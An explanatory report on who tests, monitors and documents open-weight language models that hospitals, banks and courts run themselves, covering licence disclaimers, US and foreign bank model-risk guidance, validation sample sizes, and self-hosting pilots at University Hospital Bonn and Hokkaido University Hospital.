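# Who tests, monitors and documents open-weight AI models that hospitals, banks and courts run themselves

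## What an institution takes on when it runs an open-weight model itself

A large language model consists of software and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine what text the model generates for a given input. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the models. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, publish their weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Some hospitals, banks and courts now run such models themselves to summarise records, draft letters or search internal rules. This lets them keep control of their data, but they give up having an accountable vendor, meaning a supplier bound by contract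 or regulation to test its product, support it and answer for its faults.

The usual definition of open source requires an account of a model's training data as well as open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found that no developer supplied the required account. DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 models (2026) describes the data for the main phase of training only as public internet data and licensed datasets. An institution therefore cannot work out from the training data how such a model handles pathology reports or loan files, and has to test the model on them.

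Self-hosting means that an institution runs a model itself on machines it controls, which can be rented. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the UK Department for Business and Trade put open models on Amazon's cloud computers, inside a private network isolated from the public internet. An institution can also use an open-weight model hosted by another company. When Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it on one online marketplace. A bank that sends its documents to one of those providers relies on an outside supplier, which may not be the company that trained the model.

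The downloaded weights are only one part of a local installation, which also includes the numerical precision at which they are stored, the serving software that passes requests to the model, the standing instructions (prompts), the tools the model can call and the documents connected to it. A change in any part can change the answers. Quantisation, for example, means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on less hardware. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, describe a 140-gigabyte model that shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, and warn that quantisation can reduce accuracy, above all in diagnostic reasoning. Other parts can be specific to one institution. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, connected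 a model to nearly 8,000 files of manuals, fee rules and guidelines. The hospital cannot share these files, so outsiders cannot test the full installation.

### Why institutions choose it

Confidential data is usually the first reason an institution runs a model itself. Lambert's department handles trade negotiations and personal data from businesses. Nahm and colleagues focus on skin clinics, where photographs may identify patients with stigmatised conditions. Privacy law does not always require an in-house model. In the United States, a hospital can lawfully send patient data to an outside AI company that signs a business associate agreement. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the hospital then depends on that company's data policies and prices. The hospital in Hokkaido has less choice, because it processes patient data inside a closed network from which staff cannot use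 an outside model.

Control over versions matters almost as much to anyone who has to test a model. Vendors routinely retire model versions within months, according to Nahm and colleagues, and each time a hospital has to revalidate the tools it built on the old one. A downloaded model stays the same, and nobody can recall its weights after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer who discovers a serious fault can therefore publish a corrected model but cannot repair the copies already in use.

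The cost argument for running a model locally is weaker than it looks because it leaves out staff time, which makes up most of the cost of testing, monitoring and record-keeping. Nahm and colleagues price a suitable workstation at roughly $3,500, or a computer with a single powerful graphics processor at about $2,000, compared with cloud subscriptions of $30 to $60 per user per month. For a practice with four clinicians, two years of subscriptions cost about as much as the workstation. Nahm and colleagues ask for studies that also count IT staffing and the handling of incidents. Lambert, whose department needed larger machines, lists cost among the biggest difficulties and reports that several teams share the hardware to keep it down.

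Capability is no longer much of an objection to running an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

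Those figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few institutions can run. Willison reports that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, more than the combined memory of the eight data-centre processors in the Hokkaido machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the workstations Nahm and colleagues describe run models of 14 to 33 billion. A small clinic is therefore probably much more than three months behind. Nahm and colleagues still recommend closed models in the cloud for the hardest diagnostic questions.

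### The work itself

The institution first states the system's intended use, meaning the task, users and setting for which it tests and approves the system. "Drafting discharge summaries in German for a ward doctor to correct" is specific enough to test, unlike "helping doctors", because somebody can say what a good summary contains and which mistakes would be dangerous.

Validation means gathering evidence, before use and after changes, that a system does its intended job well enough, and finding its limits. Monitoring means checking after launch that the system still performs as it did in validation. This is needed even if the model file never changes, because the conditions around it change. For example, patients differ from year to year, staff write their notes differently, or a department adopts a new form. Specialists call the resulting gradual loss of performance drift, and Nahm and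 colleagues warn that an isolated installation can drift for longer before anyone notices.

Documentation means keeping records that let someone who was not there reconstruct what was running, the test results and who approved the use. Nahm and colleagues propose a model card for each installed model, a short record of the exact weights, quantisation, hardware, deployment date, intended use, validation data and uses to avoid. They also propose an audit log of prompts, outputs, clinicians' corrections and harmful events. The log contains confidential data, so the institution has to guard it as carefully as the records the model processes.

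The following tasks are illustrations, one intended use for each kind of institution.

| | Hospital: drafting discharge summaries | Bank: extracting figures from loan files | Court: summarising filings for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Doctors compare a sample of drafts with the patients' records and count omissions and inventions | Analysts run the model on old files with known figures and measure the error rate | Clerks check each cited case and each party's stated claims against the filings |
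| Monitoring | A doctor rechecks some signed summaries every month | Staff rerun the same test files after every software update | The registry counts the corrections that judges make |
| Documentation | The IT department keeps the model card and the audit log | The bank lists the model with its owner, approved use and last test date | The registry notes which version produced the summary in which case |

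These tasks require time and people who can recognize a correct answer, but not access to the weights.

### Who does it under three arrangements

A hospital that wants AI-drafted summaries can buy a product made for that purpose, build its own tool on a vendor's general model accessed over the internet, or host an open-weight model itself. The usual division of the work is roughly as follows, though a contract or statute can change any entry.

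| Task | Vendor's finished product | Vendor's model over the internet | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for the intended use | Vendor, for the use it advertises; the institution checks local cases | Institution; the vendor tests the general model | Institution |
| Announcing changes | Vendor | Vendor for the model, institution for its own prompts and tools | Institution, which makes every change itself |
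| Fixing faults | Vendor | Vendor for the model and service, institution for what it built on them | Institution, or a contractor it pays |
| Keeping records | Vendor on design and tests, institution on use | Vendor on the service, institution on tests and use | Institution |
| Reporting incidents | Vendor, where a regulator covers the product; the institution alerts the vendor | Institution for its own tool, vendor for failures of the service | Institution, often with nobody upstream obliged to act |
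| Paying for harm | Vendor and institution, as contract and law divide it | Largely the institution, if the contract caps the vendor's liability | Institution, as far as the licence can decide it |

The biggest drop in outside testing comes between the first column and the second. An institution that builds on a general model over the internet already has to test its own use, because the vendor does not know what that use is. DeepSeek's V4 documentation, for example, covers both ways of using the model. Customers who use V4 over the internet fall under the company's terms of service, and those who download it fall under a free licence. DeepSeek describes the same intended use for both groups, which is everyday purposes such as answering questions and general agent tasks. The documentation gives a hospital in either group no evidence about discharge summaries.

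Self-hosting removes the operator, the company that keeps the service running, repairs it and sends notices when something changes. An institution can pay a firm to do some of this work by installing and maintaining an open-weight model. The contract determines the firm's duties, which may or may not include testing the model for its intended use.

### What the licences disclaim

The licence is usually the institution's only legal tie to the developer. DeepSeek publishes the V4 weights under the MIT License, a short, widely used free-software licence that disclaims warranties and liability. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), released with its Kimi K2 model, keeps that disclaimer and adds a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

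Under the MIT License wording, the developer supplies the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and accepts no liability for claims or damages arising from the software or its use, whether in contract, in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) or on another ground. The developer specifically disclaims three warranties that the law might otherwise read into a supply of goods: merchantability (roughly, that the thing is of ordinary acceptable quality), non-infringement of anyone's rights, and fitness for a particular purpose. The last matters most to a hospital or a bank, because it would amount to an assurance that the model suits discharge summaries or loan files. Without that assurance, the institution has to rely on its own validation for evidence that the model is suitable.

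Moonshot AI wrote a new licence for Kimi K3 with a broader disclaimer. It expressly refuses any warranty for the software and for "any output and results therefrom", which includes the text the model generates. The licence also extends the exclusion of liability to the company's affiliates and requires users to comply with applicable laws. Large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, and products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both conditions, but only if third parties get no access to the model, its capabilities or its outputs. A hospital that searches its own manuals clearly qualifies. A large bank that shows customers answers from the model may not, and could have to display the name.

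These terms are unsurprising, since a developer that gives a model away for purposes it cannot foresee has little reason to guarantee the results. But the licence does not bind a patient harmed by a wrong summary, who never accepted it. Whom that patient can sue depends partly on whether the law treats the hospital as the system's user or as its maker.

Someone still has to do the testing, monitoring and record-keeping that the developer has declined, and there are four main views on who should do it. One, familiar from bank guidance on model risk, is that whoever runs a model must validate it, regardless of who built it. A more hopeful view is that running the model in-house makes this easier, because the institution can keep the version fixed and test it on its own records. Critics reply that this leaves the work to small hospitals, banks and courts that lack the staff and money to do it.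 Others want developers and shared testing bodies to supply most of the evidence, leaving each institution to check what is specific to its own installation.

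## The view that whoever runs a model must validate it

Bank supervisors in the United States developed this view long before banks had language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published general guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it with a revised text, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies use "model risk" to mean the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Model risk management means listing, testing, challenging and monitoring the models a bank relies on.

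### Why the duty falls on the user

The damage a model's output can do depends on the decision someone bases on it, the amount of money involved and whether anyone checks the output first. Suppose two banks download the same open-weight model, one to tidy up the minutes of internal meetings and the other to describe borrowers to a loan committee. An invented figure in the minutes is embarrassing, but one in a borrower's description can lead to a bad loan. The developer has probably never heard of either bank and cannot test for this difference in risk.

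According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), similar models may present different risks at different banks, and even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Each bank is therefore ultimately responsible for adopting practices that suit its own risks.

This argument is stronger for testing a particular use than for testing the model itself, because the developer knows things about how the model was built that no user can find out. It also doesn't mean that the bank's own staff must do all the work. The agencies accept validation of a vendor's product "either by internal or outside parties", and ask banks that bring in outside help to oversee it properly. The bank remains responsible for getting the validation done and for judging whether the result is good enough for its purpose.

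### The 2026 guidance applied to credit memos

A hypothetical bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers to draft credit memos, which describe a business borrower's finances, collateral and prospects for the people who decide on the loan. The bank produces 3,000 memos a year, and an analyst corrects and signs each one. SR 26-2 does not formally cover generative models such as this one, but a bank could still follow its principles.

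The bank would first write down the model's purpose and then judge how much depends on the model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call this materiality and derive it from exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio. The bank judges purpose qualitatively, and models that help it manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally rank as riskier. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

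A model that drafts memos for the whole business loan book scores high on both counts, but its exposure also depends on how much the analysts rely on it. As long as they rewrite every draft from the loan file, the model does little more than save them typing. Once they trust it and sign after a quick read, the committee is in effect deciding on the model's text, even though the model and its stated purpose haven't changed. The bank would notice this only if it measured how much the analysts alter the drafts.

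The agencies weigh materiality together with inherent risk, which comes from a model's assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its inputs. They also recommend assessing risk in aggregate, because several models may share data or methods and fail at the same time. This matters more for a general-purpose model than for a credit scorecard, which does one job. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. The bank in the example might use the same weights to draft memos and to help the internal reviewers who recheck old loans. If the model tends to overlook notes about pending lawsuits, it will miss them both in the memo and in the later review.

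Finding faults like that requires what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and the standing to get the model changed. No single person is likely to have all the expertise needed to review the memo drafter. An experienced credit officer can see that a memo has ignored a weak guarantor, but may not know that the software cut off the last forty pages of the loan file. An engineer can find the missing pages without realising that they contained the guarantor's accounts. Neither should be someone who built the tool or earns a bonus on loan volume. The agencies do not insist on a separate department for this, since they think the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than how the bank is organised.

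#### Conceptual soundness

Reviewers judge a model's conceptual soundness by examining and documenting its design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its builders ran. With a traditional scorecard, they can check directly that more debt lowers the score. This part of the guidance is the hardest to apply to an open-weight language model. The bank has every parameter but cannot tell from them why the model wrote a given sentence, and the developer has usually disclosed little about the training data.

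Where a theoretical evaluation is impractical, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which trace what influenced an output, or benchmarking against other models. The bank could run a second model on the same loan files and investigate where the two disagree. Agreement would be weak evidence that they are right, though, because models trained on much the same internet text may make the same mistakes. The bank could also fully document the parts it designed itself, such as the prompt, the memo template and the software that selects pages from the loan file.

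Unknown training data also makes it harder to choose test files. The agencies' suggestions include out-of-sample testing, which uses data the builders did not use, and out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period. If the bank tests the model on old annual reports of listed companies, the model may have been trained on those reports and on news of what later happened to the companies. Confidential files on private firms are safer. Files the bank created after the developer released the weights are safest, because they cannot have been in the training data.

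#### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual defaults, but a memo written by a model contains dozens of statements and often no forecast. Whether the loan is repaid is a poor guide to the memo's quality, because people made the lending decision and the bank never learns whether rejected borrowers would have repaid. It is more practical for reviewers to check the memo against the loan file and count critical errors, meaning false statements, inventions or omissions that could cause harm if someone used the memo uncorrected.

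The sample size limits what such a count can show. If reviewers check a random sample of *n* drafts and find no critical error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 clean drafts the upper limit is 1%, or as many as 30 faulty drafts among the year's 3,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 drafts, as many as the bank produces in a year. The agencies set no pass mark, so the bank has to choose its own threshold and judge how many of the possible 30 faulty drafts its analysts would catch.

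#### Monitoring and the inventory

Monitoring continues the comparison after launch. The memo drafter might do well on manufacturers but badly once the bank starts lending to farms, whose income is seasonal. The agencies suggest adjusting or redeveloping a model whose performance slips, or adding an overlay, which is a correction that the bank applies to the output. Retraining a large language model is a much bigger job than the routine recalibration of a scorecard, so the bank would probably rely more on overlays. For example, it could use ordinary software to recalculate every ratio in a memo.

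The bank keeps an inventory of its models, which should hold enough information for it to understand their risks individually and together. Because risk depends on use, the memo drafter and the loan-review assistant need separate entries even though they use the same language model. Each entry needs its own owner, approved use and test date. Both should name the shared weights, so that someone who finds a fault in one application knows to check the other. They also have to identify the rest of the local installation.

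#### The passage on third parties

The agencies' passage on vendors fits a downloaded model well because it covers "vendor and other third-party products", including "data, parameter values, or complete models", and open weights are parameter values from a third party. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, but hold that the principles still apply. They recommend that the bank understand the product's design, development data and performance, monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose, and document and justify any customisation.

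This advice is easier to follow when a vendor sells the model. A bank can refuse to buy until the vendor answers its questions, but it has no such leverage over a developer who gives the model away.

It is unclear which department of a bank should handle an unmodified open-weight model that runs on the bank's own servers. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, tells banks to put the models they build or tune under model risk management, and those they access through a vendor under their rules for third parties. The unmodified model fits neither group. SR 26-2 is a better guide because the agencies apply the same principles to third-party models as to a bank's own.

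### Where the guidance stops

The agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) in the third footnote of SR 26-2, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The memo drafter might fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a memo is mostly text.

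Despite the exclusion, the guidance still covers non-generative AI, including an open-weight model that a bank adapts to estimate the probability of default without generating text. It also covers a traditional scorecard that uses figures a language model extracted from loan files. The agencies count input quality towards a model's inherent risk, so the bank would need evidence that the extraction works.

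Bank size also limits the guidance's reach. In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many or complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC also points to its 2025 clarification that community banks do not have to validate their models every year.

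Even large banks are free to depart from the agencies' guidance on model risk. It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies say they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

For generative AI, the agencies expect a bank to determine the right controls through its existing risk management and governance. The bank keeps the duty, but the agencies don't describe how to carry it out. In April they promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), took this in May as a sign that formal guidance was coming. But a request for information only gathers views, as The Financial Express'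 *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* explains. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request. It does list guidance on third-party risk, proposed in September, for which the OCC extended the comment period in November.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. It considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems because its April guidance already covers other AI systems.

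The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can check, for example, whether a bank has defined what a system may do, who is accountable for it, how the bank would cope if the system failed, and what evidence there is that the controls work. The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

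The risk tiers depend more on consequences than on technical sophistication. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use by the harm it could do, how much agency they give the system and how much human oversight it has. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Uses with more serious consequences may need more human oversight and more independent validation.

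The memo drafter in that example may carry more risk than its drafting role suggests. Its drafts lead to decisions about credit, and if analysts sign them unread, very little human oversight is left. Two banks could correctly put the same model in different tiers if analysts read the drafts at one bank but not at the other.

The OCC says only that some established model risk principles "may be instructive" for validating and monitoring these systems, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the potential consequences, the system's rate of change, its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models, and its non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs. For the memo drafter, non-determinism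 is a reason to run each test file several times, but the fixed weights remove one reason for frequent retesting.

The rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The OCC lists third-party and vendor risk as a separate component under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. Morrison Foerster also list provenance, meaning where a system comes from, as a factor in risk classification and as a detail a bank may record in its inventory. A bank running a downloaded model would have trouble establishing its provenance if it could not say which copy of the weights it installed or where it got them.

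Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. In practice, banks may still treat it much like a requirement. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it is not legally binding. Banks also have good reason to have test results ready if they know from the framework what an examiner may ask.

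### State examiners and other countries

The OCC examines only national banks and other federally chartered institutions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own AI framework on 16 September 2026, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The framework also covers state-licensed financial companies that are not banks, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

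State regulators' AI framework includes the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). For a small state-chartered bank that runs its own model, an examiner's list of documents is probably a more practical guide than SR 26-2, which the federal agencies wrote mainly for banks above $30 billion.

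Supervisors in other countries define a model more broadly. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition includes qualitative outputs, so it covers a drafted memo more easily than the American definition does. The authority expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model meets the bank's own validation standards, and to validate how it uses the model. A bank can validate its own use of an open-weight model, but it will find it harder to show that the developer met its standards unless the developer has published much more than general benchmark scores.

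Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI methods and models from outside suppliers, and it applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of every size, in proportion to their risks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, including generative AI and agents, for all financial institutions in November 2025. These texts weaken the American agencies' reason for the exclusion, because the Canadian and Singaporean supervisors faced the same fast-moving technology and still covered it. They kept to general principles, which leaves the choice of tests and error thresholds largely to the institution.

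### What banks disclose

Banks have said more about what their self-hosted models do than about how they tested them. Bank of Jiangsu, a large regional bank in eastern China, announced in February 2025 that it had installed two DeepSeek models locally, one to check contracts and the other to help reconcile valuations. Both tasks are good candidates for validation because they are narrow and staff can verify the answers. But an announcement like this does not give outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests or judge whether the reviewers were independent.

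Such reports are rarely public, for good reason. A full report on the memo drafter would describe confidential loan files and weaknesses in the bank's controls. As a result, hardly anyone outside a bank except its examiners can check whether it has validated the model. Another bank that downloads the same model cannot learn from the faults the first bank found and must look for them itself.

Examiners may have little to compare a bank's validation methods with. In its spring 2026 risk report, which Goodwin quotes, the OCC lists "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems of advanced AI. The OCC also says banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions. Banks may therefore come to rely on these systems for important decisions before agreeing on how to test them.

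### Whether a duty without a standard is empty

Critics object that a duty to validate means little if nobody specifies what counts as validation. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the April text leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. It cites a 978% increase in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, as well as gaps in standard insurance policies. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, since it covers all industries and hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. The complaint about the guidance is still fair, because a bank could check 30 drafts or 3,000 and in either case say that it had validated its memo drafter.

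Supervisors reply that the obligation comes from banks' general duty to operate in a safe and sound manner and within the law, not from the model risk guidance. Newsroom America reports that the OCC expects this of all bank activities, whether the technology is traditional or new. If a bank bases loans on memos that nobody has tested, examiners can treat that as an unsafe practice even without a rule about language models. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that regulators may find definitive guidance impractical while the technology changes so fast, but that banks still have to face its risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some usable tools.

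A uniform standard could also cause problems. If risk depends on use, a single permitted error rate would be too strict for meeting minutes and too lax for loan decisions. A fixed list of tests might also encourage banks to run only those tests. Banks that want more direction can find some in voluntary material. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the US Treasury issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services in February 2026, the first two of six planned resources.

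The reply shows that the duty has legal force, but much of that force takes effect late. To find an unsafe practice, an examiner must notice the problem and be willing to act on it, perhaps after the bank has used the model for a year. A validation standard would set out what the bank should do before the first memo. The supervisors could narrow the gap without prescribing an error rate, for instance by expecting every bank to record its threshold for critical errors in advance, along with the size of its test sample and the name of the person who approved the result. The bank would still decide how much error to tolerate, but an examiner could hold it to that decision.

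How much the duty achieves in the meantime depends on the examiners. Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) that regulators have stepped up their efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Schroeder reports that American regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on advanced models and how they monitor them. The regulators' power to follow up is in dispute. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on federal regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their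 guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

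## The view that running the model in-house makes validation easier

Institutions remain responsible for testing generative AI even where supervisors say little about how to do it. Supporters of self-hosting in medicine accept this duty and argue that a hospital can meet it more easily if it also controls the model. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "operational trust" that such control provides, including privacy, auditability and stable versions, from "decisional trust", which depends on whether an output is reliable enough for a clinician to act on. Running a model in-house directly provides much of the operational trust, but it helps with decisional trust only if the hospital uses its control to test the outputs.

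### The case for control

A test result holds only for the version tested. If a hospital checks 300 discharge summaries from a vendor's model in March and the vendor changes the model in May, the March result no longer describes the system in use. Nahm and colleagues add that vendors optimise their updates for a general audience, so a change that suits most customers can disrupt a clinical workflow.

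When a hospital runs a model from downloaded weights, no vendor can change or withdraw the version it has validated. The hospital can run an old and a new model side by side on the same records, switch when the results justify it, and go back if the new model disappoints. It can also investigate complaints better, because when a doctor reports a dangerous summary from three months ago, it can put the same record through the same model again. Reproducing the summary may take several attempts, since a model can give different outputs for the same input even when operators try to prevent it, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

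A hospital that keeps prompts and outputs on its own machines can also build test sets from real cases without negotiating access with an outside company. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can keep control of its validation procedures and its rules for passing a case to a doctor.

The last argument is that an institution can inspect and tune the weights. Nahm and colleagues give the example of skin-lesion software that is less accurate on darker skin. A clinic with the weights can retrain such a model on images from its own patients. A clinic can also audit a closed model for bias, if it may lawfully send images to the vendor, by working out the accuracy for each skin type from the model's answers. Nahm and colleagues therefore go too far when they call such an audit impossible without access to the weights. The clinic does need the weights to correct the fault itself, but it then has to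 validate the corrected model again.

### Bonn's radiology pilot

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn in Germany introduced a self-hosted model, from choosing the server to the first week of use. The hospital ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The team quantised the model to fit it into the processors' combined 640 gigabytes of memory.

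#### Testing the isolation

Patient data can leak even when a model runs on local hardware. The Bonn team considered several ways this could happen, including malicious code hidden in the model files, a compromised open-source component and stolen passwords. Its server accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The chat interface and the model run in containers (sealed-off software environments) with no route to the internet. Firewall rules restrict any link to another hospital service, such as the staff directory, to a fixed address.

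Automated tests check these barriers by trying to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, comparing the firewall's rules with the intended ones and checking the encryption settings. They also confirm that the system shuts the containers down if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible. The installation passed every test, and the monitoring software detected no breach during the pilot.

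This is a good example of in-house validation because the requirement is clear, a machine can check it, and the hospital can repeat the check after each software update. The team has also published the deployment package, so other hospitals can reuse the tests. Medical content is much harder to test this way, since no program can reliably decide whether a radiology report's conclusion has left out something important.

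#### Five approvals

The team defined the intended use as text support in radiology, without autonomous clinical decisions. It then needed the agreement of five internal bodies:

- The board of directors provided the money and the formal basis for running the system.
- The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the data flows and safeguards, and limited how long the hospital may keep chats.
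- The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the software architecture and access controls.
- The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not monitor staff through usage statistics.
- The compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer under the EU AI Act and concentrated on human oversight, transparency and training. Staff cannot log in until they have completed a course on AI.

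None of the conditions that Nowak and colleagues list requires a particular level of accuracy. The radiologist who reads the output is the safeguard against errors in it.

#### The week in July

In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, used the system in their daily work for a week. They could use any of ten prompt templates whenever one seemed useful. Afterwards they rated each template they had used and reported whether they had seen no critical errors, one, or several.

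| Template | Users | Saw one critical error | Saw several | Median quality rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Structuring a CT report | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Correcting language | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Recommendations from guidelines | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
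| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Writing emails | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Translating | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

Six templates had no reported critical errors. The template for drafting conclusions had the most, with three of 16 users reporting at least one. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it transforms a text than when it has to produce new content. This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Two of the 18 users who had the model correct existing reports also saw critical errors, one of them several. That template goes beyond language editing, since it also asks the model to comment on medical correctness and missing details.

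The absence of reported errors is weak evidence that the less popular templates are reliable. If none of the 13 users of language correction saw a critical error in a week, the share of radiologists who would see one could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level used for the bank's memos. For translation, which had two users, the figure is 78%.

The numbers are also counts of people, so the error rate for the drafts can't be calculated from them. The three radiologists who reported errors in conclusions saw at least five between them. If the 16 users drafted 80 conclusions, at least 6% of the drafts were faulty. If they drafted 320, the minimum falls below 2%. The system recorded data on each interaction, but the published results do not include how often staff used each template.

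The week went well technically. Users' median ratings were 10 out of 10 for stability, 9 for ease of use and 7 for speed. But the load was light, with 40 requests in the busiest hour and never more than two at once. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how the service will perform under heavy use, and the hospital now offers it to more than 10,000 employees.

### Hokkaido's document assistant

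The model on Hokkaido University Hospital's platform can rewrite text, search the hospital's documents, read scanned forms, run calculations and return finished files.

#### Choosing the model

Enda and colleagues compared three open-weight models that fitted on their server: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1 (from the Chinese company Z.ai). On the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 points, well above the pass mark. GLM-5.1 scored 481 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 475, although these two received only the text of questions with images. On the text-only questions, the three models scored within a point of each other.

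The examination therefore had little influence on the team's choice. The team picked Kimi K2.6 because it could read images, accept long documents and leave enough memory for several people to use it at once. The score may also be an unreliable measure of medical ability, because the examination took place in February 2026, two months before the model's release, and the team could not establish whether the questions were in the training data.

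#### The 180 questions

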